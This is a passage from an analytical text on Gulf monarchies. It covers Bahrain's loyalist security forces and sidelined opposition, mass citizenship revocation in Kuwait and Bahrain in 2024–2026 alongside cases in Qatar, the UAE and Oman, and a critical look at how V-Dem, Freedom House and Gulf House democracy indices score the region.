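Officers and many of the troops are Sunni Bahrainis, and members of the Al Khalifa hold the top commands. None of the Shia in Gengler's survey who gave an occupation worked in the police or the army. Bahrain recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria for many of the lower ranks, especially in the riot police. In March 2011, during the crackdown, a foundation linked to the Pakistani army advertised in Pakistan for former soldiers to join Bahrain's National Guard. In July, Al Jazeera reported that at least 2,500 had been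 hired.

A recruit to the security forces from Baluchistan, in western Pakistan, has no relatives among the protesters and may not speak Arabic. His pay, housing and right to live in the country all come from the government, so he would lose all three if he disobeyed. Some recruits become citizens. The opposition calls this "political naturalization" and accuses the state of trying to change the balance between the sects, since naturalized Sunnis and their children can vote.

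Other Gulf rulers have also hired foreign soldiers. Oman's army recruited heavily from Baluchistan for much of the twentieth century, including during the war in Dhofar. In May 2011 the New York Times reported that the UAE was forming a battalion of 800 foreigners, many of them Colombians, with the help of Erik Prince, the founder of the American security company Blackwater. Documents the newspaper obtained listed putting down revolts inside the country among the battalion's possible tasks.

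It's difficult to say how much foreign recruits mattered in Bahrain. The Sunni citizens in the security forces also stayed loyal, and might have done so without the foreigners, as the Syrian army's mostly Alawite officers did in the years that followed. Saudi troops also supported them. But a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work may still be limited by its need for some of them to police the rest, and with enough rent it can remove that limit by hiring foreigners. The Commission of Inquiry recommended that Bahrain bring members of all its communities into the security forces.

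### The elected chamber without Al-Wefaq

Al-Wefaq's 18 deputies resigned in protest at the killings of February 2011. The movement boycotted the by-elections that September, and fewer than one in five voters turned out in the contested districts. It also boycotted the 2014 general election after further talks with the government failed. Police arrested its leader, Ali Salman, that December, and he later received a life sentence on charges of spying for Qatar.

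A court dissolved Al-Wefaq in July 2016 on charges that included supporting violence and inviting foreign interference. The secular society Waad was dissolved in 2017. In 2018 a law barred former members of dissolved societies from standing for parliament, which excluded thousands of people.

In the November 2022 election, more than 330 candidates, 73 of them women, competed for the 40 seats, and the authorities reported a first-round turnout of 73 percent, according to TRT World's *Bahrain elects new parliament members, record number of women*. Eight women won, a record. But turnout was a poor measure of approval because the largest opposition movement could not run, and voters could not show how much support it still had.

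Some independents did enter parliament, and the war of 2026 showed the limits on their dissent. On 27 April the government took citizenship from 69 people, including whole families, for sympathizing with Iran's attacks on Bahrain. Three deputies criticized the measures in the House the next day. The king accused lawmakers of siding with traitors and told them to apologize or join those who had left the country, Anadolu Agency reported. On 7 May the House expelled all three, including its first deputy speaker, Abdulnabi Salman. Okaz's *بسبب «الهجمات الإيرانية».. البرلمان البحريني يُسقط عضوية 3 نواب* (2026) reports that 37 deputies, all the other members of the House, had signed the request to expel them.

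The vote was unanimous, but some of the 37 may have agreed with the king in the middle of a war, and others may have feared being next.

Al-Wefaq has been dissolved but still issues statements. In September 2026 it condemned a decree that lets the interior minister appoint local headmen, called mukhtars, without consulting residents, according to ABNA's *Al-Wefaq* (2026). ABNA is a Shia news agency based in Iran, and reaching readers through such an outlet makes it easier for the government to call Al-Wefaq an Iranian client.

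Bahrain's next parliamentary election was due in November 2026, but the king has almost certainly prolonged the House's term instead. On 30 August he issued a decree, printed in Akhbar Al Khaleej's *جلالة الملك المعظم يصدر مرسوماً بقانون رقم (39) لسنة 2026* (2026), that allows the prime minister to keep municipal councils in office if a royal order prolongs the House's term. Two weeks later deputies told Akhbar Al Khaleej their priorities for an "exceptional" fifth session, although a four-year term normally has four. The king opened that session on 11 October, the Bahraini newspaper Al-Watan reported. The constitution lets him prolong the term for up to two years, which could keep the present deputies in their seats until late 2028.

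## Revoking citizenship in Kuwait, Bahrain and the other Gulf states

After Bahrain's government took citizenship from 69 people in April 2026, it tried to deport some of them. Losing citizenship does more harm in a Gulf monarchy than elsewhere because public jobs, housing, free health care and many other benefits come with nationality. By deciding who is a citizen, a government also decides who shares in the oil money, who may vote where there are elections, and whom it can expel.

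Kuwait has revoked citizenship on a much larger scale than its neighbors. Since March 2024 it has taken citizenship from more than 70,000 people, few of them known critics of the government. An April 2026 law explicitly bars courts from reviewing these decisions.

### Original citizens, naturalized citizens and the bidoon

Kuwait's Nationality Law of 1959 divided citizens into two classes. Kuwaitis "by origin" were people who had settled in the country before 1920 and stayed until 1959, along with their descendants in the male line. Everyone else who received citizenship was naturalized. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* traces the 1920 cutoff to a wall that Kuwaitis built that year against tribal attacks. The historian Farah al-Naqib, cited in the article, found that townspeople could more easily prove they belonged because they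 had birth certificates and land papers. Bedouins often could not prove it because they moved with their herds and kept few written records.

Other long-settled people received no nationality. Kuwaitis call them bidoon, Arabic for "without". Many belong to tribes that ranged across parts of Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia before the borders existed. Bidoon men held most of the lowest-ranking posts in the Kuwaiti army when Iraq invaded in 1990, and the authorities later accused them of treason. The number of bidoon fell from 220,000 in 1991 to 85,000 in 2018, according to figures a United Nations expert presented to Kuwait's delegation in August 2026. The delegation replied that some had gone home or sought asylum abroad. Kuwait naturalized only 17,200 bidoon between 1992 and 2018. Rights groups and scholars now put the remaining population at 90,000 to more than 100,000.

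The government calls the bidoon illegal residents and says they conceal their real nationality. Some may do so, but officials decide each case themselves, and people cannot appeal a refusal to naturalize them. According to UN Geneva, the delegation said that about 35,000 bidoon children were enrolled in education and that a 2011 decision made medical treatment free. Bidoon still face restrictions on identity papers, jobs, housing and travel, and they have no claim to the public salary or building plot that citizens can expect.

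Members of Kuwait's ruling family have changed the size of the citizenry before. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who hoped to become crown prince, registered large numbers of Bedouins as Kuwaitis by origin to gain voters and deputies who would support him. New Lines Magazine cites Jill Crystal's finding that the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975, and the number of Bedouin deputies from 14 to 23 out of 50. After the Iraqi occupation, a 1994 law made the children of naturalized citizens Kuwaitis by origin too. The Bedouin families that the rulers had brought into politics as allies later supplied much of the parliamentary opposition.

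Some Kuwaitis from older families resented this. In 2009 the politician Mohammed al-Juwaihel started a satellite channel that accused Bedouins of being Saudis who had come "to seize Kuwait's wealth and resources". About 5,000 people demonstrated against the channel, and the government shut it down, but al-Juwaihel won a seat in the National Assembly in 2012. Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah brought similar ideas into government. In his first speech to the Assembly, in December 2023, he accused ministers and deputies of harming the country through their handling of citizenship.

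### Kuwait's campaign since March 2024

On 4 March 2024 Kuwait's government revoked the citizenship of eight women and three men, including Hakim al-Mutairi, the founder of the Islamist Ummah Party, who lived in Turkey. Later that month the interior ministry opened a hotline for reporting forgers and people with a second nationality, under the slogan "Every citizen is a guard". Only a few dozen people lost their citizenship in the first weeks. The numbers began to rise quickly in October, five months after the emir suspended parliament.

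A committee chaired by the interior minister, Fahad Yousef al-Sabah, runs the campaign. Its other members include senior ministers and the cabinet's secretary general. The committee reviews nationality files, checks claimed ancestry with DNA tests and iris scans, and sends recommendations to the cabinet (The National, 2025). The government then publishes the names in the official gazette, where many people first learn that they are no longer Kuwaiti.

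The largest group to lose citizenship was women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. The government abolished this route to citizenship and revoked the citizenship granted through it since 1987. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent tracker that counts names in the gazette, estimates that 31,703 of these women lost their citizenship between 12 December 2024 and 8 February 2025. For comparison, ARY News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* cites official data showing that 38,505 women acquired citizenship through marriage between 1993 and 2020.

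Many of these women had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti. Sharifa, a 60-year-old widow born and raised in Kuwait, told New Lines Magazine that she found her name on a list in December 2024. She had been married to a Kuwaiti for 21 years. When she brought documents to a government office to prove her citizenship, a police officer sent her to a hall where other women were waiting to surrender theirs.

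The committee has also taken citizenship from people whom earlier governments had naturalized for "honorable services". One of them is Ahmed al-Tarabulsi, who kept goal for Kuwait at the 1982 World Cup, became an army colonel and later gave the call to prayer on state television. In April 2026 the campaign expanded to include children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers.

### The legal grounds and the two laws of 2026

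Kuwaiti law distinguishes between losing citizenship, having it withdrawn and having it revoked, though the practical result is much the same. The table lists the main grounds, based on ARY News and on Arab Times' *Revised law redefines who qualifies as Kuwaiti citizen* (2026), which summarizes the law as revised in April 2026. The new ground under Article 14 dates from August.

| Article | Who can lose citizenship | Main grounds | Relatives |
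|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Any Kuwaiti | Voluntarily acquiring a foreign nationality | A naturalized wife loses hers unless she asks to keep it; minor children lose theirs if the father's new nationality covers them |
| 13 | Naturalized Kuwaitis | Certain crimes, threats to state security and other listed cases | People who acquired citizenship through that person usually lose it too |
| 14 | Any Kuwaiti | Serious acts against the state; adding a false relative to a nationality file | Descendants who knew about the false entry |
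| 21 bis A | Anyone with a nationality certificate | Fraud or false statements in obtaining it | Everyone who acquired citizenship through the holder |

The revision of 13 April 2026, Decree-Law 52, takes away every benefit of citizenship from people who lose it under Article 11 or several other provisions. Someone who knowingly gives investigators false information about nationality can go to prison for up to seven years. The decree also defines all nationality decisions as acts of sovereignty, so no court can review them.

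Kuwaiti courts had mostly treated nationality this way already, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026), and an elected parliament did not change that. After the 2016 election, some deputies proposed giving judges power over revocation, but the Group of 80, a pressure group of Kuwaitis by origin, campaigned successfully against it. The Assembly could at least have questioned the interior minister about the present campaign, and probably would have.

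Decree-Law 52, issued in April, also reversed the change of 1994. Children born to a naturalized father now count as naturalized themselves, even if they were born in Kuwait and have never had another nationality. Decree-Law 79, the August ban on voting by naturalized citizens, therefore also applies to their children, grandchildren and later descendants in the male line. Without the April definition, it might have affected only people who had personally acquired citizenship. Othman Khalil Othman, an Egyptian adviser to the committee that drafted the constitution, warned in 1962 that such inheritance was "extremely harsh" because grandchildren would remain naturalized indefinitely.

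Officials justified the voting ban by citing Article 82 of the constitution, which requires members of the Assembly to be Kuwaiti by origin. IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* points out that Article 82 does not restrict who may vote. The ban also covers appointment to any representative body, which could include municipal councils, and it has no expiry date.

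The August decree also introduced electronic nationality certificates, which citizens can use wherever a service requires the paper version. The interior minister sets the rules for canceling or suspending them, according to Khaleej Times' *Kuwait amends nationality law; naturalised citizens no longer eligible to vote* (2026). An official could presumably suspend an electronic certificate much faster than police could collect a paper one.

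### How many people have lost Kuwaiti citizenship

The most careful public count, by the Newsroom Initiative, found that 71,059 people had lost Kuwaiti citizenship by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 percent of an official citizen population of 1.545 million. Lists published since then add at least 2,400 names. More than 2,000 of these appeared in June, and the gazette gave no specific legal grounds for them, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). The government was still publishing names in November, when 35 people lost their citizenship for acquiring another one.

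Kuwait's government has not published a running total of people who have lost their nationality. The interior minister told the newspaper Al-Qabas in August 2025 that the number was close to 50,000, so his ministry evidently keeps a count. In August 2026, members of the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination asked Kuwait's delegation more than once for the total, and one mentioned reports of around 70,000. The delegation defended the policy but gave no figure.

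None of these counts includes everyone affected, because many decrees also cover unnamed people who acquired citizenship through someone on the list. Gulf News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest nationality withdrawal decrees* describes six decrees of October 2026, most of which also covered uncounted dependants of this kind. Estimates that include dependants usually range from 250,000 to 300,000 people. New Lines Magazine attributes this range to an unnamed Kuwaiti academic and says later sources confirmed it. The range is between 16 and 19 percent of the official number of citizens, although Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, calls it almost a quarter of the Kuwaiti population.

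The higher estimate is possible but requires large families. Children of a Kuwaiti father get their citizenship from him, so they do not lose it when their mother does. Excluding the 31,703 wives, the April count is about 39,400 people, who would need an average of four to six dependants each to bring the total to 250,000 or 300,000. A decree could easily affect that many if it covers a grandfather and all his descendants, but one against a young man with a second passport might affect nobody else. Until the government publishes its figures, the firmer number is the roughly 71,000 people named by April 2026, though the true total is certainly higher.

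### Critics on the lists

Political opponents are a small part of the campaign, but the government's treatment of them is easier to interpret. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwaiti citizenship revoked from family of political dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri* describes a decree that took citizenship from the relatives of an activist who had publicly opposed the government. Al-Kathiri said the family had no other nationality. A source close to the family told the organization that the interior minister had threatened five times to strip al-Kathiri's father of his citizenship if he did not silence his son. The account comes from one unnamed source with an obvious interest in the case, but it describes a direct threat, which is rare in the evidence about this campaign.

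Other critics had a second nationality, which gave the government a legal reason to act against them. When a UN committee member asked about a journalist who had lost his citizenship, the delegation replied that he had voluntarily become an American and that prosecutors had charged him in March 2026 with spreading false information. Both statements may be true, but because the law bans dual nationality, the government can enforce it against a critic and leave a quieter dual national alone, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is doing so.

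In *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, a Jadaliyya roundtable of scholars, Saher Sawdawi argues that the campaign combines the old practice of punishing dissent with a newer attempt to remove people for who they supposedly are. Another participant, Ali M, thinks the campaign's size makes it harder to tell whether the government is targeting any single group. A critic who loses his citizenship along with a thousand others attracts less attention than one who loses it alone.

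### The government's reasons and its promises

The government presents the campaign as a correction of old fraud, and some of the fraud was real. New Lines Magazine reports a secondhand story about a stateless shepherd who gave three sheep to an official on the naturalization committee. The official took the completed file of an applicant nobody could find and put the shepherd's photograph on it, making him a Kuwaiti by origin with someone else's name and tribe. The story fits what historians know about how loosely officials handled citizenship in those decades.

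Fraud cannot explain why the government acted against tens of thousands of wives, whose marriages had entitled them to citizenship. Officials also appeal to national identity. In March 2025 the emir prayed for help in giving the country back to its original inhabitants, free of "the impurities that have clung to it". Kuwait's UN delegation denied any racial discrimination and said the state was exercising a sovereign right on clear legal grounds. At a UN review in 2025, Kuwait had already rejected other governments' recommendations about the revocations, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

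The delegation also told the committee about safeguards for people who lost Kuwaiti nationality. It said they returned to their previous nationality. If that was impossible, it said, Kuwait would regulate their status and keep providing basic services, and they and their families could continue to work, study and receive pensions. The cabinet set up a grievance committee in March 2025, and the government promised to treat foreign wives who had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti as if they were still citizens. The delegation said the state had reviewed 2,700 complaints from women.

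Stockwood, writing for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, reports that people who lose their nationality must hand in their identity documents and sign a paper stating that they gave up their citizenship voluntarily. They receive a temporary document for stateless people and have a year to recover an old nationality or find a new one, though someone whose grandfather was naturalized may have no earlier nationality to recover. Without a valid identity document, they can lose access to bank accounts, medical care, schools, jobs and pensions.

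The accounts partly describe different people. Stockwood notes exceptions that let foreign wives keep jobs or businesses, and other groups do not seem to have received them. But even the wives' safeguards are weak, because they depend on the government that revoked the women's citizenship. At the UN, the head of Kuwait's delegation cited the article of the constitution that guarantees everyone access to the courts. Four months earlier, Decree-Law 52 had removed that access for anyone challenging the loss of their nationality.

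### Bahrain

Bahrain began revoking citizenship on a large scale after the 2011 uprising. In November 2012 the interior ministry revoked the citizenship of 31 people, including two former Al-Wefaq deputies. The Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy, a group run by exiles in London, counted at least 990 people who lost their citizenship between 2012 and 2019. Global Voices' *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,000 by 2020 and describes mass trials in 2018 and 2019, in which about 300 people lost their citizenship on terrorism charges. Some of the people who lost their citizenship in these years had joined the Islamic State, while others were clerics, activists and politicians.

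In April 2019 King Hamad restored the citizenship of 551 people who had lost it through criminal convictions, more than half the number BIRD had counted. Because they regained it by the king's decision and not through a successful appeal, the restoration also showed that citizenship depended on his favor.

Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* reports that a 2019 amendment let Bahrain's cabinet revoke citizenship without a royal decree and ended the requirement to publish names. In 2024 another decree classified revocations as sovereign acts, so courts could no longer review them. Kuwait did the same in 2026.

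Bahrain revoked the citizenship of 69 people on 27 April 2026. The interior ministry described them as "of non-Bahraini origin" and accused them of sympathizing with and glorifying Iran's attacks, or of spying for foreign parties. Human Rights Watch and BIRD describe them as Shia Muslims of Iranian descent, and estimate that up to 14 percent of Bahrainis share this background. According to BIRD's analysis, 33 of the 69 were children, the youngest 19 days old, and at least 46 people became stateless. One family had documents showing it had held Bahraini nationality for more than a century.

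The two organizations spoke to nine of the people affected and two relatives of others, so their findings may not apply to all 69, and BIRD has long campaigned against the Bahraini government. But the ages are hard to reconcile with the ministry's explanation. Some of the adults may have spied or praised the attacks, and BIRD itself found that authorities had prosecuted five of them, including two who received life sentences for espionage. Since a baby could not have done either, the government apparently punished families for what it believed relatives had done, or treated Iranian ancestry as a reason for suspicion.

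The people had to sign papers agreeing to leave. Officials tried to send some to Iran but failed, and sent others to Türkiye, which returned them. Bahrain then held people in a hotel and sent some to Oman. One woman told the researchers that her family was now spread across four countries.

### Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman

Qatar's best-known case is that of the Al-Ghufran, a clan of the Al Murra tribe whose members began losing their nationality in 1996. Some of them had supported a failed attempt that year to restore the emir's deposed father, Khalifa bin Hamad Al Thani, to power. The authorities later justified the revocations by saying that members of the clan held Saudi nationality. Thousands of people lost their citizenship, and most of them could have had no part in the coup attempt. Many got it back, but in 2019 Human Rights Watch found families who were still stateless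 and could not legally work or own property.

The United Arab Emirates used revocation against the reform movement of 2011. Within a year of a petition for an elected parliament, the authorities had taken citizenship from seven men linked to the Islamist group Al-Islah, including some who had signed the petition. The UAE has also arranged passports from the Comoros, a poor island state off East Africa, for many of its stateless residents. The passport gave a stateless person a legal identity but made him a foreigner whom the government could deport. In 2012 the UAE deported Ahmed Abdulkhaleq, a stateless blogger arrested in 2011 over online criticism, who ended up in Thailand with a Comoros passport.

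Since 2021 the UAE has also offered citizenship to selected investors, doctors, scientists and artists, who may keep their original nationality. They cannot apply for citizenship themselves; rulers and senior officials nominate them. Claire Beaugrand, who studies Kuwait's stateless population, contrasts this approach with Kuwait's in a quote published by Jadaliyya. Both governments keep the citizenry small, but the UAE adds people it considers useful while Kuwait has removed athletes, soldiers and artists it once rewarded.

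A nationality law that Oman issued in February 2025 allows the government to revoke the citizenship of anyone who insults the sultan or the country, or who belongs to a group whose ideas the government considers harmful to Oman. No campaign like Kuwait's or Bahrain's has followed, but a citizen who criticizes the sultan now risks losing his nationality as well as imprisonment.

### Why a government might want fewer citizens

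One possible motive for revoking citizenship is to leave more rent for each remaining citizen. If a government distributes a fixed amount of rent among its citizens and removes a share *s* of them, the amount per remaining citizen grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). Removing 71,059 of Kuwait's 1.545 million citizens would raise that amount by 4.8 percent. If 250,000 to 300,000 people lost their benefits, the increase would be 19 to 24 percent.

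Kuwait's salaries and subsidies come to almost 14,000 dinars per citizen, by the crude calculation made earlier. At that rate, ending this spending on 71,059 people would save at most about 1 billion dinars a year, a seventh of the 2025–2026 deficit, and ending it for 250,000 would save 3.5 billion, or about half the deficit. The actual saving so far must be much smaller. A woman who has lost the citizenship she gained by marriage may still live with her Kuwaiti husband and use the same subsidized electricity, and the government has promised that women like her can keep their jobs and pensions.

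There is little direct evidence that the rulers are revoking citizenship to save money. Al-Juwaihel complained that outsiders were taking Kuwait's wealth, and Beaugrand thinks the emir wants to distribute money preferentially to "authentic" citizens. But officials have not presented the campaign as a budget measure. When a Saudi television host suggested in March 2025 that the campaign might shrink the population, Kuwait's interior minister replied, "Let the population be whatever it will", provided it descended from native Kuwaitis. Resentment over money may help explain why some citizens support the campaign, even if it did not lead the emir to start it.

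Disciplining critics is the other obvious motive, and there is better evidence for it. The first Kuwaiti list included an exiled opposition leader. Targeting relatives' citizenship also gives a critic's parents, children and cousins a reason to ask him to be quiet, as with the reported threats against al-Kathiri's father. In Bahrain, the king told lawmakers who objected to the revocations to apologize or join those who had left. Sawdawi finds it striking that well-established people in Kuwaiti society lost their citizenship without meaningful protest, and attributes this to the suspension of the constitution and parliament, a harsh new state security law, and the troubled state of the region and the world.

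However, Kuwait would not need to act against 31,703 wives if it wanted only to frighten its critics. A threat works best when people believe that obedience will protect them, and Kuwait has weakened that belief. The authorities posthumously withdrew citizenship from a former commander of the Amiri Guard, which also affected his dependants, and the October 2026 lists included the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). If loyal soldiers and rich businessmen can lose their citizenship over their ancestry, good behavior seems to offer little security. People with doubtful papers may nevertheless stay quiet so that nobody has a reason to open their file. Relatives can also now blackmail some of them. New Lines Magazine describes a man whose adoptive father registered him under a dead son's name, and whose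 adoptive brothers now demand thousands of dinars to keep the secret.

The best-supported motive for the mass revocations is a wish to change who belongs to the nation. The emir and his interior minister have said so openly, and both laws of 2026 favor descent from the families of 1920. The revocations would also weaken the tribal opposition if elections return, because many of its voters descend from naturalized citizens. This electoral motive explains the treatment of the wives less well, since naturalized citizens had to wait 30 years to vote. Beaugrand connects the wives' exclusion to an idea of citizenship that passes only from father to child.

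Kuwait's government stopped publishing lists of people who had lost their citizenship when war with Iran began in February 2026, possibly because it did not want to anger families whose support it needed during the attacks. It named more than 2,000 people within days of the April ceasefire. But after the ceasefire collapsed in July, the emir took the vote from naturalized citizens in August and the government published new lists in the autumn.

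## How democracy and accountability indices score the Gulf monarchies

In 2024, Kuwait closed its parliament and Qatar ended its council elections. These changes affected the countries' scores in published democracy indices, though often only in the second decimal place. In an index designed for the Gulf, Kuwait lost points but stayed in first place.

For most of these indices, experts answer a fixed list of questions about a country's politics, and a formula combines their answers into a numerical score. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the questions and the formula.

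### The latest scores

The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, whose expert ratings Eibl and Hertog used, publishes the most detailed scores. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) rates 179 countries for 2025 on scales from 0 to 1. Its liberal democracy index has two parts. The electoral part covers elections, suffrage, and the freedoms that make elections meaningful. The liberal part covers the courts, the rule of law, civil liberties, and the legislature's ability to restrain the government.

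The table shows these scores beside those of the Political Participation Index, which Gulf House compiles only for the six monarchies and scores out of 1,000. The figure after ± is one standard deviation and shows how uncertain the V-Dem estimate is.

| State | V-Dem liberal democracy, 2025 | V-Dem electoral part | V-Dem liberal part | Gulf House, 2024 | Gulf House, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
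| Oman | 0.14 ± 0.019 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 449 | 471 |
| Kuwait | 0.13 ± 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 501 | 488 |
| Qatar | 0.09 ± 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 480 | 464 |
| UAE | 0.08 ± 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 330 | 337 |
| Bahrain | 0.06 ± 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 434 | 434 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 ± 0.013 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 255 | 270 |

For comparison, Denmark has the highest score on the liberal democracy index, 0.88, and the average country scores 0.37. Nord and colleagues also sort countries into four regime types, and they put all six monarchies in the lowest, "closed autocracy", with China and North Korea.

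Bahrain's V-Dem electoral score is more than four times Qatar's, but its overall score, for liberal democracy, is lower. Electoral scores this low add very little to the overall score, so nearly all of it comes from the liberal component. In each of the six states, the overall score is within about 0.03 of a quarter of the liberal component score. Qatar ranks above Bahrain because experts rate its courts and civil liberties higher, even though Bahrainis elect a chamber of parliament and Qataris no longer do.

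### V-Dem's electoral formula, worked for Kuwait

V-Dem calculates the electoral score from five components, each between 0 and 1. Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* (2023) quotes the formula from the project's codebook. With *o* for elected officials, *c* for clean elections, *a* for freedom of association, *s* for suffrage and *f* for freedom of expression, it is

score = ½ (*o* × *c* × *a* × *s* × *f*) + ½ (*o*/8 + *c*/4 + *a*/4 + *s*/8 + *f*/4)

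The first half multiplies the components, so a zero on any one of them makes that half zero. This reflects the idea that a democracy is only as strong as its weakest component, since a clean election means little if the winners hold no power. The second half is a weighted average, so a country gets partial credit for the components it has.

Kuwait scored 0.14. Nord and colleagues' country table gives only this total, so a worked example has to assume some of the component values. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026), the elected officials component, *o*, depends largely on how the head of government and the cabinet get their posts. Kuwait's emir appoints the prime minister and no parliament is sitting, so *o* is presumably 0. Elections are suspended, so *c* is presumably 0 too. The suffrage component, *s*, measures the legal right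 to vote, which adult Kuwaitis still had in 2025, so it should be close to 1.

The product is then 0, which leaves

0.14 = ½ (*a*/4 + 1/8 + *f*/4)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1/8 gives *a*/4 + *f*/4 = 0.155, so *a* + *f* = 0.62. On these assumptions, freedom of association and freedom of expression together score 0.62 out of a possible 2 and contribute about 0.08 to Kuwait's total. Suffrage contributes 0.0625, so almost half of Kuwait's electoral score would come from the right to vote, even though the government is not holding elections.

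The formula also limits the score of a monarchy whose ruler chooses the government if V-Dem gives it no credit for elected officials, even if its assembly can block laws and force ministers out of office. When *o* is 0 and everything else is perfect, the score is ½ × 7/8, or about 0.44.

### Freedom House and the other worldwide indices

Freedom House, an American organization, scores countries out of 100 by adding up 0 to 4 points for each of 25 questions, 10 on political rights and 15 on civil liberties. In the 2026 edition, Saudi Arabia scored one point on each of nine questions and zero on the other 16, for a total of 9.

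Only one of Saudi Arabia's 9 points from Freedom House is for political rights, and it comes from the question about safeguards against official corruption. That point does not show that anyone answers to citizens, because such safeguards can make officials answer to the king, as when he dismissed his civil service minister in 2017.

The Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries from 0 to 10 by averaging five categories, including elections, civil liberties, political participation and political culture. The World Bank's Voice and Accountability indicator combines other organizations' ratings and surveys. It has drawn on Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem, so its agreement with them is only weak evidence that they are right. The bank also publishes a Government Effectiveness indicator, which covers public services and the civil service. A country can score well on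 this indicator and poorly on Voice and Accountability, because a ruler who answers to nobody can still provide efficient public services.

The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI), from a German foundation, also separates political change from the quality of government. BTI's *The deceptive allure of imagery* (2024) gives the Middle East and North Africa an average of 3.47 out of 10 for political transformation, the lowest it has recorded for any region. Saudi Arabia gained 0.23 points on this measure and 0.37 on governance. BTI credits Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman with weakening the once-dominant clerics and loosening state control over arts and culture, but warns against confusing this with genuine political reform. The warning is sensible, but it also means that a country's political transformation score can rise without its citizens gaining any more say in government. The same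 text lists "Sheikh Hamad of Qatar" among current rulers, though he abdicated in 2013. This error is only weak evidence about the accuracy of the country scores, but they too depend on people's judgment and knowledge.

### Why Kuwait stayed first in the Gulf House index

The Gulf House index has ten scales. The largest, worth 150 points each, cover general elections, freedom of opinion, and access to senior posts. The others cover political organizations, civil society, minorities, women and youth, foreign communities, transparency, and the constitution.

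In the 2024 edition, Gulf House lowered Kuwait's score by 33 points because parliament was closed and articles of the constitution were suspended. Kuwait lost 23 points on elections, seven on political organizations, six on constitutional life and two on freedom of opinion. It gained a few points elsewhere, including four because fewer members of the ruling family sat in the cabinet. Its total of 501 was still 21 points higher than Qatar's.

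This is partly because elections and constitutional life together account for only a fifth of the index, and a country can do reasonably well on the rest without a parliament. Kuwait also kept most of its points for elections, where its score fell from 101 to 78 out of 150. The next table shows how Gulf House distributed these points in the 2025 edition, when Kuwait's election score had not changed.

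| Item and maximum | Kuwait | Bahrain | Qatar | Oman | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bodies are elected (20) | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Power of elected institutions (50) | 24 | 14 | 22 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Effectiveness of elected institutions (40) | 18 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Electoral system and districts (40) | 31 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (150) | 78 | 53 | 49 | 44 | 24 | 22 |

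Kuwait has the highest scores for the power and effectiveness of its elected institutions, although its parliament is closed. Gulf House explains that the Assembly "has relatively influential powers" and lists its rights to question ministers and withdraw confidence from them. Those rights are still in the constitution, but no deputies are in office to use them. Qatar scores 22 for the power of elected institutions, twice Oman's score, even though Omani voters still elect the Shura Council. The emir has suspended seven articles of Kuwait's constitution, but the country still gets 6 points out of 10 for complying with it.

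If Kuwait and Qatar received no points for the power and effectiveness of elected institutions, Kuwait would have 446 points in 2025 and Qatar 430. Oman would then lead with 471, and Bahrain would overtake Qatar. This estimate is slightly too low for Qatar, which still elects a municipal council, but it shows that Kuwait ranks first only because it gets points for a parliament that does not meet.

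Gulf House's treatment of Kuwait is partly defensible. Its researchers say they look at how far participation has become part of constitutional and legal institutions rather than relying on tribal and family consultation. By that standard, Kuwait's constitution should still count for something while parts of it are suspended, since the Assembly has returned from two earlier closures with its powers intact. However, Gulf House also defines political participation as people's "actual and effective involvement" in decisions, and a closed parliament offers none. Scoring dormant rights separately would avoid the contradiction.

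The 2025 edition reflects more of what has happened since. Kuwait lost another 13 points and fell below 500. Seven of those points were for the representation of groups and minorities, possibly because of the citizenship campaign. Qatar fell the most, by 16 points, but only nine of those were on the elections scale, for the end of Shura Council elections. Oman gained 22 points and moved into second place, partly because the authorities had become more tolerant of activists and let some exiled critics come home. Its nine-point gain for civil society would offset a loss as large as Qatar's for abolishing a national vote.

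### Scores near the floor

The six monarchies score between 0.05 and 0.14 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, and the differences between them are small relative to the uncertainty. Oman scores 0.01 higher than Kuwait, but the standard deviations are 0.019 for Oman and 0.015 for Kuwait, so their order could easily be reversed. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives some confidence that Oman and Kuwait score higher than Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, but it does not clearly separate any of the six from the next one down.

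Low scores also leave little room to record further decline. Nord and colleagues count a country as "autocratizing" when its electoral score falls by at least 0.1 over a few years, and treat a total change below 0.05 as noise. Saudi Arabia scores 0.02, so it cannot fall by either amount and would not qualify even if the king abolished the Consultative Council and banned every petition.

Qatar is close to this limit. Nord and colleagues list it among the "near misses", countries whose electoral score has changed by more than 0.05 but less than 0.1. Because Qatar now scores 0.03, a change that large must have been a fall. The worked formula may explain it, since a drop in suffrage from 1 to 0 lowers the score by exactly 0.0625 when the product is already 0. That would fit the end of national elections in November 2024, though other components may have changed as well. Qatar's score was already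 too low to fall by the threshold of 0.1.

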